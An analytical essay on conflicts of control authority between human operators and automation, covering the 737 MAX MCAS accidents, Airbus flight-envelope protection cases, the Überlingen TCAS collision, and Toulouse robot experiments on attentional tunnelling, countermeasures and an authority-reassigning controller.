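On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor on the captain's side that a repair shop had miscalibrated. It read about 20 degrees too high. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began trimming nose-down and the captain trimmed back, more than twenty times in all. In the last minute or so he handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The stabiliser moved further nose-down with each cycle until neither pilot could hold the aircraft, and it dived into the Java Sea.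 All 189 people on board died.

The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew used the cut-out switches and reached their destination. According to KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, the crew left an incomplete entry in the defect log and nobody fixed the fault. The FAA took the crew's success as evidence that an average crew with no warning could diagnose the failure and handle it with existing procedures. One flight was weak evidence for that, particularly since a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit and could watch while the other two flew.

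On 7 November the FAA ordered operators to add instructions for this failure to their manuals. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report gives the movements of the stabiliser in units, where a lower number means more nose-down:

| Seconds after the first MCAS command | What happened | Stabiliser |
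|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS trims nose-down for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 12 | Crew trim nose-up | to 2.4 |
| 20 | MCAS trims nose-down again | to 0.4 |
| 28 | Crew trim nose-up | to 2.3 |
| 35 | First officer calls for the cut-out switches and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 41 | MCAS issues a third command, which has no effect | No movement |
| 114 | First officer reports that trimming by hand is not working | About 2.1 to 2.3 |
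| 191 | Crew make two brief electric trim inputs | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 200 | MCAS trims nose-down for five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| About 223 | Recording ends | |

Unlike the Lion Air crew, these pilots identified the right switches, and did so within 35 seconds. But when they used them, the stabiliser was still far from its starting position. With the electric motor off, the crew had sole control of the stabiliser but had to move it by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft soon exceeded its maximum operating speed. This increased the air load on the stabiliser, and the crew apparently could not move it.

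Electric trim worked again at 191 seconds, so the cut-out switches must have been back in their normal position, which also allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser again. The crew could have trimmed the aircraft fully before switching off the motor or reduced thrust early. They could also have held the trim switch for much longer at the end, because MCAS could not act while a pilot was trimming. These options were harder to see in the cockpit than they are in a table, because a stall warning was shaking the column and the two sets of instruments disagreed about the airspeed.

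Investigators still disagree about some of the causes. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the final Ethiopian report, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs that MCAS made after receiving erroneous sensor data. The NTSB objected that something, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and that the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this. It also called the report's criticism that MCAS documentation was missing misleading, since Boeing had informed all operators four months before the crash. The NTSB did not dispute in either objection that MCAS pushed the nose down in response to the bad data.

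### What the MCAS redesign changed

The aircraft stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months. The FAA then approved a redesign that restricts MCAS at three points:

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | One sensor | Two sensors; no activation if they differ by more than 5.5° |
| Repetition | A new command after each pilot trim input | One activation for each genuine rise in angle of attack |
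| Size | A fixed amount added to any stabiliser position | Stops while the elevators can still control pitch |

The two flight control computers now also monitor each other's trim commands and shut down erroneous ones. Boeing made the sensor-disagreement warning standard. Previously it had worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing also wrote or revised eight emergency procedures, and pilots had to complete special training before flying the aircraft again.

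The redesign left MCAS with preset rather than adaptive authority. If a pilot trims against it, MCAS pauses, and when the pilot releases the switch, it may resume and use whatever remains of its single allowance. It does not treat the pilot's input as evidence that its data might be wrong, but it no longer needs to, because the allowance is too small to overpower the pilot. Boeing's *737 Updates*, the company's current account of the system, says that MCAS will never command more than a pilot can counteract with the control column alone.

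Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* stresses how little Boeing had to change to make a false MCAS activation harmless. That is a fair description of the software, but regulators' concerns went beyond MCAS. Their review found another, extremely unlikely, computer fault that would have required pilots to respond promptly. EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* says the European regulator began with MCAS and quickly widened its work to the entire flight control system and human factors. After the first accident, the FAA had relied on a crew procedure. In 2020 it required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

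### When flight-envelope protection opposes the pilot

MCAS changed how the aircraft felt near a stall. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners go further and prevent the pilot from stalling at all while their computers are working normally. This is part of flight-envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within set limits of angle of attack, speed, bank and structural load. The protection is hard, meaning that the computers override the pilot near a limit. If a pilot pulls the sidestick fully back, they raise the nose only as far as the limit allows.

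On 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 was approaching Bilbao at night in strong, rapidly changing winds. It began to sink close to the ground. The captain decided to go around, and both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, but the angle-of-attack protection had activated and kept the nose from rising. The aircraft hit the runway hard enough to collapse its nose gear. All 143 people on board survived, but the aircraft never flew again.

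Spanish investigators concluded that the protection had kept the aircraft from raising its nose to land when gusts coincided with simultaneous sidestick inputs, a combination the designers had not considered. The sensors correctly showed a rapidly rising angle of attack, and the protection acted to prevent a stall while the pilots were reacting to the runway a few metres below. They could have switched off the protection by disabling some of the computers, but pilots have no time to do that in the last seconds of an approach. Airbus later changed the software so that the aircraft would respond better to a nose-up command in such conditions.

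On 7 October 2008, the same type of protection activated on Qantas flight 72, an A330 at 37,000 feet, although the aircraft was not about to stall. One of its three air-data units had begun sending brief spikes of false data. The flight control computers compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally ignored such spikes, but their algorithm could not handle two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. It accepted a false high angle, and the computers pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back at once but at first felt no response. The aircraft lost 650 feet before he regained control, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again.

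More than 100 people were injured, many of them because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed. They could not have prevented either dive, since each began without warning and the false command was over before they could have diagnosed it. Airbus redesigned the algorithm that checks the angle of attack but did not give the pilot more authority over the protection, because the protection had responded correctly to a false angle reading.

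A more recent event shows that bad data can also come from inside a flight control computer. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its crew. Airbus suspected that intense solar radiation had corrupted data in a computer that controls the elevators, and in late November it asked airlines to change the software or hardware on about 6,000 aircraft. European regulators reported that the autopilot had remained engaged throughout. The crew and the automation were therefore not competing for the elevators, so the case is evidence about the computers' reliability but offers little evidence about whether the crew or the automation should have final authority.

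The best-known case in favour of hard protection is US Airways flight 1549. On 15 January 2009, birds disabled both engines of the A320 soon after it left New York, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The aircraft flew slowly in the last part of the descent, and its angle-of-attack protection was active from about 150 feet until it reached the water.

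The NTSB reported that the software helped the captain by letting him pull the sidestick fully back without any risk of stalling while he judged his height over water, with only one chance to land. But the software also weakened his nose-up commands in the last 50 feet, although the aircraft had not reached its maximum permitted angle of attack. The aircraft hit the river while descending at about 12.5 feet per second, several times the rate its designers had assumed for a ditching, and the impact tore open the rear of the fuselage.

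The NTSB attributed the hard impact only partly to the software. The low approach speed had already raised the angle of attack and left the captain less room to slow the descent. No one can say with confidence that he would have landed more gently without the protection, since a slightly larger pull might also have stalled the aircraft. The board asked for better pilot training on how the protection affects the response to the sidestick, but did not ask Airbus to let pilots override the protection.

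### Überlingen, 2002: a controller against a collision warning

Letting the human overrule the machine has also led to disaster. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 carrying passengers and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS does not move the controls, so the Tupolev crew had to choose between its instruction and a conflicting one from the controller.

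The controller in Zurich noticed the danger late. He was working alone at two stations, and maintenance had reduced the functions of his radar and telephone systems. His instruction and the machine's advice reached the Tupolev seven seconds apart:

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend | No instruction |
| 36 | TCAS tells the crew to climb; they are starting to descend | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and they do |
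| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | Continues to descend |
| 8 | TCAS tells the crew to increase their climb | Continues to descend |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet | |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The TCAS advice was safe only if both crews followed it, and the aircraft would probably have missed each other if the Tupolev crew had climbed as advised or the Boeing crew had also disobeyed.

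German investigators listed the Tupolev crew's decision among the immediate causes, but they also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Some of the crew's documents gave priority to the controller, while other guidance told pilots to follow the advisory. The crew had only seconds to decide which to obey, a question the international aviation system should have settled for them. In 2003 the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

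This preset rule was more rigid, for good reasons. The two TCAS units coordinate their advice with each other, whereas the controller could not see what advice either crew had received. A pilot who decides each time whether to follow TCAS or the controller makes both aircraft's manoeuvres unsafe.

Crews now have a fixed rule about whom to obey, and a second change lets TCAS adjust its advice when a crew breaks that rule. A later version of the software monitors whether its own aircraft is following the advice, and it can reverse the advisories if both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. In a case like Überlingen, it could have told the Boeing crew to climb once it was clear that the Tupolev was descending.

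### How far the preset rule was to blame

The 2009 paper blamed preset authority for accidents like these. One can test that claim by asking whether a different authority rule would have prevented each accident, given the same data, displays and training.

| Accident | Preset rule | Relevant data | Main technical or procedural remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya | Autopilot keeps the stabiliser until disconnected | Correct | Force on the wheel disconnects the autopilot |
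| Lion Air and Ethiopian | Pilot outranks MCAS, which can try again | False | Two sensors, one activation, limited movement |
| Bilbao | Protection outranks the pilot | Correct | Different response near the limit |
| Qantas 72 | Protection outranks the pilot | False | Better checking of the data |
| Überlingen | Contradictory | Correct | Advisory outranks the controller |
| Hudson | Protection outranks the pilot | Correct | Training recommended |

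The Nagoya accident supports the claim best. The investigators found no fault in the aircraft that contributed to the accident, and they considered that letting the pilot's force on the controls disconnect the autopilot would have prevented it. But that remedy is also a preset rule, though a more sensible one, because Airbus still decided in advance who prevails. The accident is therefore strong evidence against one division of authority, but weaker evidence that authority has to be negotiated during the flight.

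The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors in the accident, including the shape of the go-around lever, the missing trim warning, an unclear manual and poor coordination between the pilots. An audible warning might have saved the aircraft even with the authority rule unchanged.

An editorial on FlightGlobal argued that the real inadequacy in such accidents is in how airlines train pilots, who must learn that "the captain is still the captain" and that computers are subordinate to him. The Nagoya evidence only partly supports this. The first officer's simulator record shows that he had completed an item on misusing the autopilot during a go-around, which was almost exactly what he later did. The commission could not determine what that lesson had involved, and the captain's training had not included it. The commission also doubted that routine training could fully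 prepare crews for such situations, because people think less flexibly under stress.

In the MAX accidents the pilots already had priority over the automation, so a rule giving them priority would not have prevented the crashes. Correct data would have prevented both. A limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser very probably would have too, even with the same false data and the same crews. A simple ranking of pilot over machine does not capture one flaw in the authority rule, which set no limit on how many times MCAS could activate again after the pilots overrode it.

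The Lion Air captain's persistence is nevertheless the best argument here for a controller that adapts. He trimmed against MCAS more than twenty times, which was good evidence that something was wrong, but each input only reset the software to activate again. A controller that took account of repeated opposition could have stopped after the second or third input. But if it had used the captain's angle-of-attack sensor to decide who was right, it would have let MCAS continue. Adaptive authority needs independent information about which agent is right. The second sensor could have supplied that information, but it also makes the simpler, preset remedy possible.

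Qantas 72 is evidence of a problem with the data far more than with authority. With a correct angle of attack, the same rule would not have intervened. Giving the captain priority would have shortened the first dive, but it would also have removed the protection in every genuine approach to a stall. Bilbao is a more serious problem for preset rules because the data were right and the rule still produced the wrong result in a situation its designers had not foreseen. At Überlingen, the crew's first need was for a clearer rule rather than a more flexible one.

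### Why accidents cannot give a failure rate

These accidents don't show how often preset authority fails. A designer needs to know what fraction of conflicts between crew and automation end in an accident. Investigators count the accidents carefully, but nobody counts the conflicts. The reports would look the same whether twenty accidents came from a hundred conflicts or from a million.

Conflicts that end well rarely leave a public record. A pilot who resolves one by pressing the disconnect button and flying on may not report it or even think of it as a conflict. Investigators know of three serious incidents before the Nagoya crash in which crews opposed the same kind of autopilot and the aircraft did not crash. These four cases can't show how often such conflicts are fatal, since the three earlier incidents came to light because they were serious.

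Accident records also leave out the rule's successes. If envelope protection stops a tired pilot from stalling on an ordinary approach, the plane lands normally and no investigator writes a report. The Hudson landing is unusual because an accident investigation recorded both the protection's benefit and its drawback. To compare a preset rule with an adaptive one, a designer would need to know which accidents each prevents and which it causes over similar flights.

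Australian investigators reported that the Qantas dive was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. That is reassuring about one flaw in one algorithm, but it doesn't measure how often pilots and envelope protection disagree, or who is usually right when they do. The two MAX accidents are hardly independent observations, since both aircraft had the same software and the same dependence on one sensor.

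Experiments such as the Toulouse simulator study can supply the missing denominator, the total number of conflicts, because researchers create every conflict and record every outcome. But researchers also choose which conflicts to create, and airline crews may meet such situations once in a career or never.

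## What a conflict does to the operator's attention

Accident reports rarely establish what a pilot was looking at while he was in conflict with the automation. The Toulouse researchers therefore staged a conflict over a ground robot and recorded the operators' eye movements and heart rates. They expected two effects. *Perseveration* is persisting in a task after the situation has made it wrong or pointless. *Attentional tunnelling* is focusing so closely on one display or task that one misses alarms elsewhere. Either can occur without the other, since perseveration is a behaviour and tunnelling is a state of attention.

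Both seemed to matter in real flying. Tessier and Dehais cite a report in which the French air accident bureau attributed more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes to tunnelling. Such a figure depends heavily on investigators' judgement, because they usually have to infer what a pilot was attending to from what the aircraft did.

### The robot with the failing battery

*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the experiment. The participants were 13 staff members of ISAE, an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse, who had all operated robots before. Each sat in a closed room and controlled an outdoor robot through a 24-inch screen. The top of the screen showed panoramic video from the robot's camera. The rest showed a map, a message panel, a bar for the mission phase, the state of the battery and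 sensors, and a label for the current mode. In "supervised" mode the robot followed waypoints by itself. Moving the joystick gave the operator control until she released it.

The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to the search area and looked for a target, a striped metal object a metre long with a short message on each side. When the robot came close, the operator got an on-screen request to take over and compare the two messages. To read them, she had to bring the camera within 1.5 metres of each side. While she did this, an experimenter triggered a simulated battery failure. The robot's safety procedure for such a failure was to return to base at once by the shortest route.

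The battery icon on the screen turned orange, and the words "Low battery" appeared below it. The mode label changed from "manual" to "supervised" and flashed twice, and the mission bar changed to "Back to base". The robot then rolled away whenever the operator released the joystick, and she could regain control by moving it again. The robot kept its plan to return however often she intervened. Tessier and Dehais classify this as competition for the steering.

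The researchers had warned participants about this failure before the mission. They had explained four possible problems, including a low battery, and described the three changes on the screen. They had told participants to let the robot go back immediately if the battery was low, made them practise each problem once and checked that they understood the procedures.

Nine of the 13 nevertheless kept trying to identify the target. They had 50 seconds to notice the failure. All nine said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had not noticed the battery warning or the other changes. Eye-tracking data supported their account of the battery warning. None of the nine had looked at that part of the screen after the failure, whereas the other four, who let the robot go home, all had.

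| During the battery failure | Nine who persisted | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | 16.77 | 3.21 |
| Share of fixation time spent on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Average number of screen areas looked at | 3.11 | 7.75 |

These differences are large, but they aren't all due to the conflict. The four who noticed the failure stopped driving, and watching a robot drive itself home takes less work than steering it around a target. Their heart rates would probably have fallen, and their eyes would have been free to wander, even if the conflict had no effect on anyone. Dehais and colleagues ran no statistical comparisons with these four because there were too few of them.

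The changes within the group of nine are better evidence, because they drove both before and after the failure. Their heart rates were significantly higher during the conflict than during the manual driving just before it, and they spent a larger share of their time on the video. But the conflict always came last, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of working longer on a difficult task. Driving had also become harder, because the robot no longer stayed where the operator left it.

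In every earlier phase, the four had spent less time looking at the video than the others and had looked at more of the screen. Their heart rates were also lower during the search and the manual driving. Dehais and colleagues suggest that such habits might predict who will get stuck. They cite an earlier flight study by Thomas and Wickens in which participants who scanned more displays were better at spotting abnormal events. The suggestion is plausible, but four people are too few to establish a pattern.

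The small sample also makes it hard to tell how common perseveration is. With nine of 13 people persisting, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 39% to 91%. Dehais and colleagues say that chance may explain part of the result. They used a real outdoor robot, which needed a team of technicians and engineers for every session. They planned to repeat the experiment indoors with smaller robots, more participants and a wider range of conflicts.

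### Looking at an alert without understanding it

Mercier and colleagues' 2010 paper reports the same scenario with 14 participants, 10 of whom persisted. The two papers probably describe many of the same people, so their counts should not be added. The 2010 paper also lists what each participant looked at.

Seven of the 10 who persisted had glanced at one or more of the three alerts. Five had looked at the mode label, three at "Back to base" and one at the battery. None of them worked out what was happening. The four who understood had all looked at the battery and at least one other alert, and they resolved the conflict in 6, 10, 18 and 35 seconds.

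So a narrow gaze cannot be the whole explanation. The mode label showed that the robot was driving itself, and "Back to base" showed where it was going, but only the battery icon showed why. A participant who was busy steering had to find at least two of these small changes and combine them, and most did not. Some of what looks like tunnelling may therefore be a fault in the display, which split one simple message across three places, none of them where the operator was looking.

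The result is also a problem for systems that treat a glance as proof of knowledge, such as the household robot built by Kolb and colleagues. Such a system would count the participant who looked at the battery icon and then persisted for 50 seconds as having known about the failure. Noticing did not ensure understanding in the Toulouse flight simulator either, where only one pilot said he had understood the autopilot's behaviour when it levelled off during a descent.

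### Whether the conflict causes the tunnelling

Tessier and Dehais describe conflict and tunnelling as a vicious circle. It begins when the machine changes its plan unexpectedly and its actions start to oppose the operator's. The operator puts most of her effort into winning back control, which narrows her attention, so she misses the information that would explain the machine's behaviour. She therefore misunderstands the situation and keeps opposing the machine, which prolongs the conflict.

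The robot experiment fits most of this account. Operators who missed the explanation fought the robot for longer, and each time it rolled away they had another reason to watch the video. But the step from conflict to narrow attention is doubtful. The three alerts appeared at the moment the conflict began, so the conflict can't explain why participants failed to notice them at first, and could only help explain why they still hadn't noticed an orange icon half a minute later.

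Attention had been narrowing before the conflict. Among the nine operators who persisted, the share of time spent looking at the video rose in every phase of the mission, including the two in which the robot drove itself and there was no conflict. They were already looking at fewer areas of the screen when they began steering by hand.

The driving task alone may produce much of this. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, had people do three computer tasks at once: keeping a moving marker on target, monitoring a system and handling communications. They measured the randomness of the participants' eye movements. When the marker needed more continuous attention, gaze became more predictable. Steering a robot by video is a similar task, and operators also do worse at it when they look away.

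Dehais and colleagues consider this explanation in their 2012 paper, but they argue that the stress of the conflict must have caused the further rise in heart rate and focus, because the task was no more visually demanding after the battery failure than before it. Their argument would be stronger if the robot had been equally easy to control in both phases. An experiment could settle the matter by showing the same three alerts to a second group while the robot stayed under manual control. If that group missed the alerts just as often, the driving would explain the misses. None of the Toulouse robot experiments included such a group.

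Dehais and colleagues also cite explanations that don't depend on stress. According to psychological theories of commitment, people find it harder to drop a goal the longer and more deeply they have committed themselves to it. The participants had spent the whole mission getting to the target, and identifying it was the point of the exercise. Another explanation is the "first failure" effect, in which operators with competing goals often miss the first failure of an automated system. The robot was doing what its procedure required, but to someone who had missed the battery warning it would have looked as if it had failed.

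### Detecting tunnelling from the eyes and the heart

A controller can help an operator whose attention has narrowed only if it detects the narrowing as it happens. Tessier and Dehais describe a method that combines five measures. Three come from the eye tracker: the share of time spent looking at the video, the number of screen areas looked at within a set interval, and the number of gaze shifts between areas. The other two are the heart rate and its standard deviation.

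The method uses fuzzy rules to combine the eye and heart measures. These rules can treat a measure as partly high, whereas an ordinary threshold gives only yes or no. One set of rules turns the eye measures into a score for focus, and another turns the heart measures into a score for cardiac stress. A final set combines the two scores into a tunnelling score, which the system reports as low, medium or high.

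Tessier and Dehais illustrate this with two participants. One never understood the conflict, and that participant's tunnelling score rose from low to high during manual driving and stayed high until the end of the mission. The other understood it, but their score also rose to high during manual driving and was still high when the conflict began. It fell only after the conflict ended, to medium in about five seconds and to low in about five more.

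Tessier and Dehais say both curves agree with the observed behaviour, and the ends of the curves do. But when the battery warning appeared, the score was high for both participants, the one who went on to miss it and the one who went on to see it. A controller that acted on the score alone would have interrupted them both during ordinary driving, before anything had gone wrong. Two participants are too few to show how often this would happen, but they do show that a high score doesn't by itself mean an operator needs help.

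In a widely used definition, the psychologist Christopher Wickens describes tunnelling as keeping attention on one source of information, one hypothesis or one goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected harm from neglecting everything else. That harm depends on what else is happening. An operator who stares at the video for 20 seconds is driving well if the battery is full but making a mistake if it is nearly empty, and their eyes move the same way in both cases. A detector therefore needs information about the mission as well as the operator. The controller could supply it, for instance by checking whether the operator has missed an important alert.

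When heart rate and eye movements are used together, heart rate is probably the weaker measure. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, found it informative when they analysed an experiment afterwards but doubted its value in real time, because emotion affects it as well as effort, people differ widely, and changes are hard to detect over short periods. They considered eye movements more reliable. Eye movements also show where on the screen the operator's attention is stuck.

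A drawback of the measures based on screen areas is that someone has to redefine the areas for every new display. Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012), in *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*, looked for signs of attentional tunnelling that would work on any display. Their program labelled each eye-tracker sample as a blink, a rapid movement or a fixation. It classed fixations shorter than 240 milliseconds as involuntary, those longer than 320 as voluntary and those in between as undetermined.

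The researchers compared 11 participants who had faced the battery failure with the ordinary alerts and 11 who had received extra help. After the failure, the groups differed in eye speed and in the time spent in involuntary and undetermined fixations. They did not differ in the time spent in rapid movements, which surprised the researchers, or in the ratio of fixations to rapid movements. The researchers could not explain the result for undetermined fixations and suggested that the thresholds they had borrowed might be wrong.

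These comparisons are less direct than they look, because Regis and colleagues treat the group without help as the tunnelling group, although four of its original 12 members had noticed the failure and let the robot go. The measures therefore separate people who received help from people who did not. A useful detector would have to identify which operators are about to miss something while they are still driving.

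Later researchers have tried other signals. *Self-Affinity of an Aircraft Pilot's Gaze Direction* (2019) examined whether a person's gaze pattern looks similar at different timescales, and whether that similarity indicates their mental state. Its 13 participants did simulated cockpit tasks at different levels of workload. *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy* applies a related measure of irregularity to detecting tunnelling in pilots. It distinguishes two forms of tunnelling, failing to see a change and failing to hear one. The robot experiment covers only the visual form, because all three of its alerts were silent.

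Recent work on robots has moved towards simpler equipment. The system in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation* estimates an operator's mental workload in real time using only an eye tracker, with no scalp electrodes, so that a robot can adapt its behaviour. This makes monitoring more practical outside a laboratory. But workload is different from tunnelling. A busy operator may still notice an alarm, so detecting high workload doesn't show whether she has missed the battery warning.

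### Taking the video away

Operators who miss one alarm may also miss a second. Instead of adding an alarm, the Toulouse group tried a *cognitive countermeasure*, which briefly removes the information the operator is concentrating on and replaces it with an explanation. Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron had first developed the idea for aircraft pilots in *GHOST*. It relies on a theory that shifting attention takes three steps: letting go of one thing, moving to another and engaging with it. An ordinary alarm gives the operator something new to engage with but doesn't make her let go of what she was concentrating on.

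In the robot experiment, the countermeasure took seven seconds:

1. The video disappeared for one second.
2. A message took its place for three seconds, explaining that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base.
3. The video came back with the message still on top of it for another three seconds.

The robot stood still throughout.

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay tested this by randomly assigning 12 participants to the ordinary alerts and 12 to the countermeasure. They excluded one person from the countermeasure group because of an eye-tracking fault. With the ordinary alerts, eight of the 12 persisted and said they had noticed nothing. With the countermeasure, all 11 understood what had happened and only one persisted. If the countermeasure had no effect, the probability of so large a difference would be about 1% (Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups).

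Before the failure, the two groups did not differ in heart rate or in time spent on the video. Afterwards, heart rate averaged 11.48 beats per minute above resting level in the group with the ordinary alerts and 1.55 above in the countermeasure group. The ordinary-alert group spent 91.13% of its time on the video, compared with 60.05% for the countermeasure group. Again, part of the difference must come from most people in the countermeasure group having stopped driving. The important result is the decision to let the robot go, and random assignment makes it much more convincing than the earlier comparison between people who happened to persist and people who didn't.

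The Toulouse researchers published slightly different counts in different places:

| Publication | Persisted with the ordinary alerts | Let the robot go with the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercier and colleagues, 2010 | 10 of 14 | 10 of 12 at once |
| Dehais and colleagues, 2011 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Tessier and Dehais, 2012 | 9 of 13 | 9 of 11 at once |

The figures in the right-hand column probably describe the same group of people. In the 2010 paper, 10 of the 12 participants gave up control immediately, one took 26 seconds, and one held on for the full 50. If the 2011 paper counts the participant who took 26 seconds as a success, and the person it dropped had complied at once, all three figures agree. However, the 2011 paper also says that all but one participant decided immediately, which doesn't fit the 26-second delay.

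The experiment cannot show which part of the countermeasure worked. Within a few seconds, the countermeasure removed the video, put a clear explanation in the middle of the operator's view and stopped the robot. The participants with the ordinary alerts got none of these. A plain sentence laid over the video might have worked as well. There is some evidence that removing the video had its own effect, because nine of the 11 participants looked at another part of the screen within the first second, before the explanation appeared. Five looked at the battery, three at the mission bar and one at the map.

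The researchers sent the countermeasure to everyone in the group at the moment the battery failed, without waiting for any sign of tunnelling. The experiment therefore shows that the message can prevent a conflict from taking hold, but not that it would free an operator who had already been struggling with the robot for half a minute, which is what the theory of the vicious circle requires. The experiment also does not test the detector, because the researchers did not use measurements of the participants' eyes or hearts to time the message.

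Blanking a display can be dangerous. An aircraft close to the ground can't wait seven seconds as a stationary robot can, and its pilot may need the instrument that the countermeasure hides. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay recommend it only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and safety is at risk, for example from a collision or a loss of control. They also want a reliable analysis of the situation before the system triggers it. They suggest that head-up displays, which project information into the pilot's forward view, might suit the method better because the same information is available elsewhere in the cockpit.

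### Operators who understand and still disagree

The two participants who kept control after seeing the countermeasure told the researchers that they had understood the conflict but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out. In the earlier flight-simulator experiment, two of the 13 pilots who received a countermeasure also continued their landing although they knew it was dangerous. The countermeasure had made these people aware of the problem, but they still disagreed with the machine.

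It is debatable whether they were perseverating. Their decision broke an explicit instruction to let the robot return immediately, so the researchers had good reason to count it as an error. But an operator who knows the battery is low, estimates how much is left and decides to spend another 26 seconds on the mission's goal is weighing one risk against another. She may be wrong about the battery, but she is hardly stuck like the other participants, who did not know why the robot kept rolling away.

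The scenario was also designed so that returning to base was always the correct response, and every operator who resisted was making a mistake. As far as the participants could know, the battery warning was always genuine. On the two 737 MAX flights, the automation was wrong, and the pilots were right to keep trimming against it. A countermeasure that removed a display and announced a dangerously high angle of attack would have repeated the sensor's error more persuasively. An explanation helps only if it is true, and none of the Toulouse robot experiments tested how many operators would obey a false warning.

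## A controller that reassigns authority during a conflict

Two operators kept hold of the joystick even though they understood the robot's plan, so explaining the plan was not enough to resolve the conflict. The Toulouse group designed a controller to determine who would steer, and the message about the battery was only one of the actions it could take. *Détection et résolution de conflits d’autorité dans un système homme-robot*, by Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, gives the fullest account of the controller.

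The controller runs on board the robot alongside three other programs. A planner works out which tasks will achieve the mission's goals, a monitor estimates the state of the robot, the operator and their surroundings, and a supervisor carries out the plan. When one agent unexpectedly takes control from the other, the controller has to determine how this affects the mission and then either accommodate the change or counter it.

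### Turning the plan into a graph of resources

The planner has a description of every task it can use. Driving to a waypoint, for example, requires position information, enough energy, the steering wheel and a safe distance from obstacles. Its effect is that the robot is at the waypoint. Whenever one task produces something that a later task requires, the later one depends on the earlier one. The controller uses these dependencies to turn the plan into a *resource graph*, in which each arrow leads from a resource to whatever needs it. Tasks, constraints and goals all count as resources here. For a drive to a waypoint called WP-Goal, the graph is small:

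Position, energy, steering wheel, safety distance → robot navigation → WP-Goal

Robot navigation can start only when all four resources on the left are ready. If one becomes unavailable during the drive, the navigation task fails, and so does the goal.

Some dependencies last longer than others. A task may need a resource only to start, in which case losing it later does no harm. It may need the resource for as long as it runs, as robot navigation needs position information. Or it may have to keep the resource until it has produced its result. Without these distinctions, the controller would report a conflict whenever a resource disappeared after a task had finished with it.

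The graph contains only the goals the agents are currently pursuing, and it grows in proportion to the number of tasks in the plan. It also changes during the mission. When the operator moves the joystick, the controller adds a task called operator navigation, which needs the steering wheel, and a goal called WP-Operator. This goal is only a placeholder because the controller has no information about where she is heading. Each link in the graph is marked with the agent that created it, and each resource has a separate record of the robot's and the operator's rights over it.

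### Two kinds of conflict

Every resource in the graph is a Petri net of the same form, so the controller needs to look for only two faulty arrangements of tokens. In a *destruction conflict*, a resource is absent although something is still using it. The cause may be a broken sensor, a failed task or a breached constraint. In a *preemption conflict*, a resource that only one agent can use at a time has two users.

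This test is the same for every mission and much simpler than working out what the operator believes. But it works only if the controller detects the operator's actions. The Ressac helicopter's software had no information about the safety pilot's switch, so it could not have added his flight to a graph. The test also misses a pilot who is alone at the controls and mistaken about the autopilot's mode, because every resource is present and has one user.

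### Three searches for a new plan

When the controller finds a conflict, it follows the arrows from the faulty resource to everything that depends on it, and collects the authority relations for those resources. It then asks the planner for a new plan. The planner searches under conditions that become looser each time it fails:

1. Keep all the goals and leave authority as it is.
2. Keep all the goals but allow authority to change.
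3. Drop one or more goals.

In the first search, the planner may redistribute tasks and resources only within existing rights. It cannot take a resource the operator is using unless the robot has preemptability over it. It must also respect any of her goals that the robot has no authority to modify. The plan can include a message to the operator.

In the second search, the controller may raise or lower either agent's authority over the disputed resource or over any other available resource that would make a plan possible. Each change moves one agent's authority by one step, for example from access to preemptability.

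The order of the last two searches is a value judgment, because it lets the robot gain authority over the operator before any goal is given up, including the robot's own. A designer who would rather have the robot miss its waypoint than have the operator lose command of the wheel would reverse the order. Mercier and colleagues justify changing authority only as a way to give the planner more options.

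### The steering example

Mercier and colleagues work through two successive conflicts over a robot's steering. At the start, the robot has access to the wheel and the operator has preemptability.

| Event | Robot's right | Operator's right | Conflict | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot drives to WP-Goal | Access | Preemptability | None | Robot steers |
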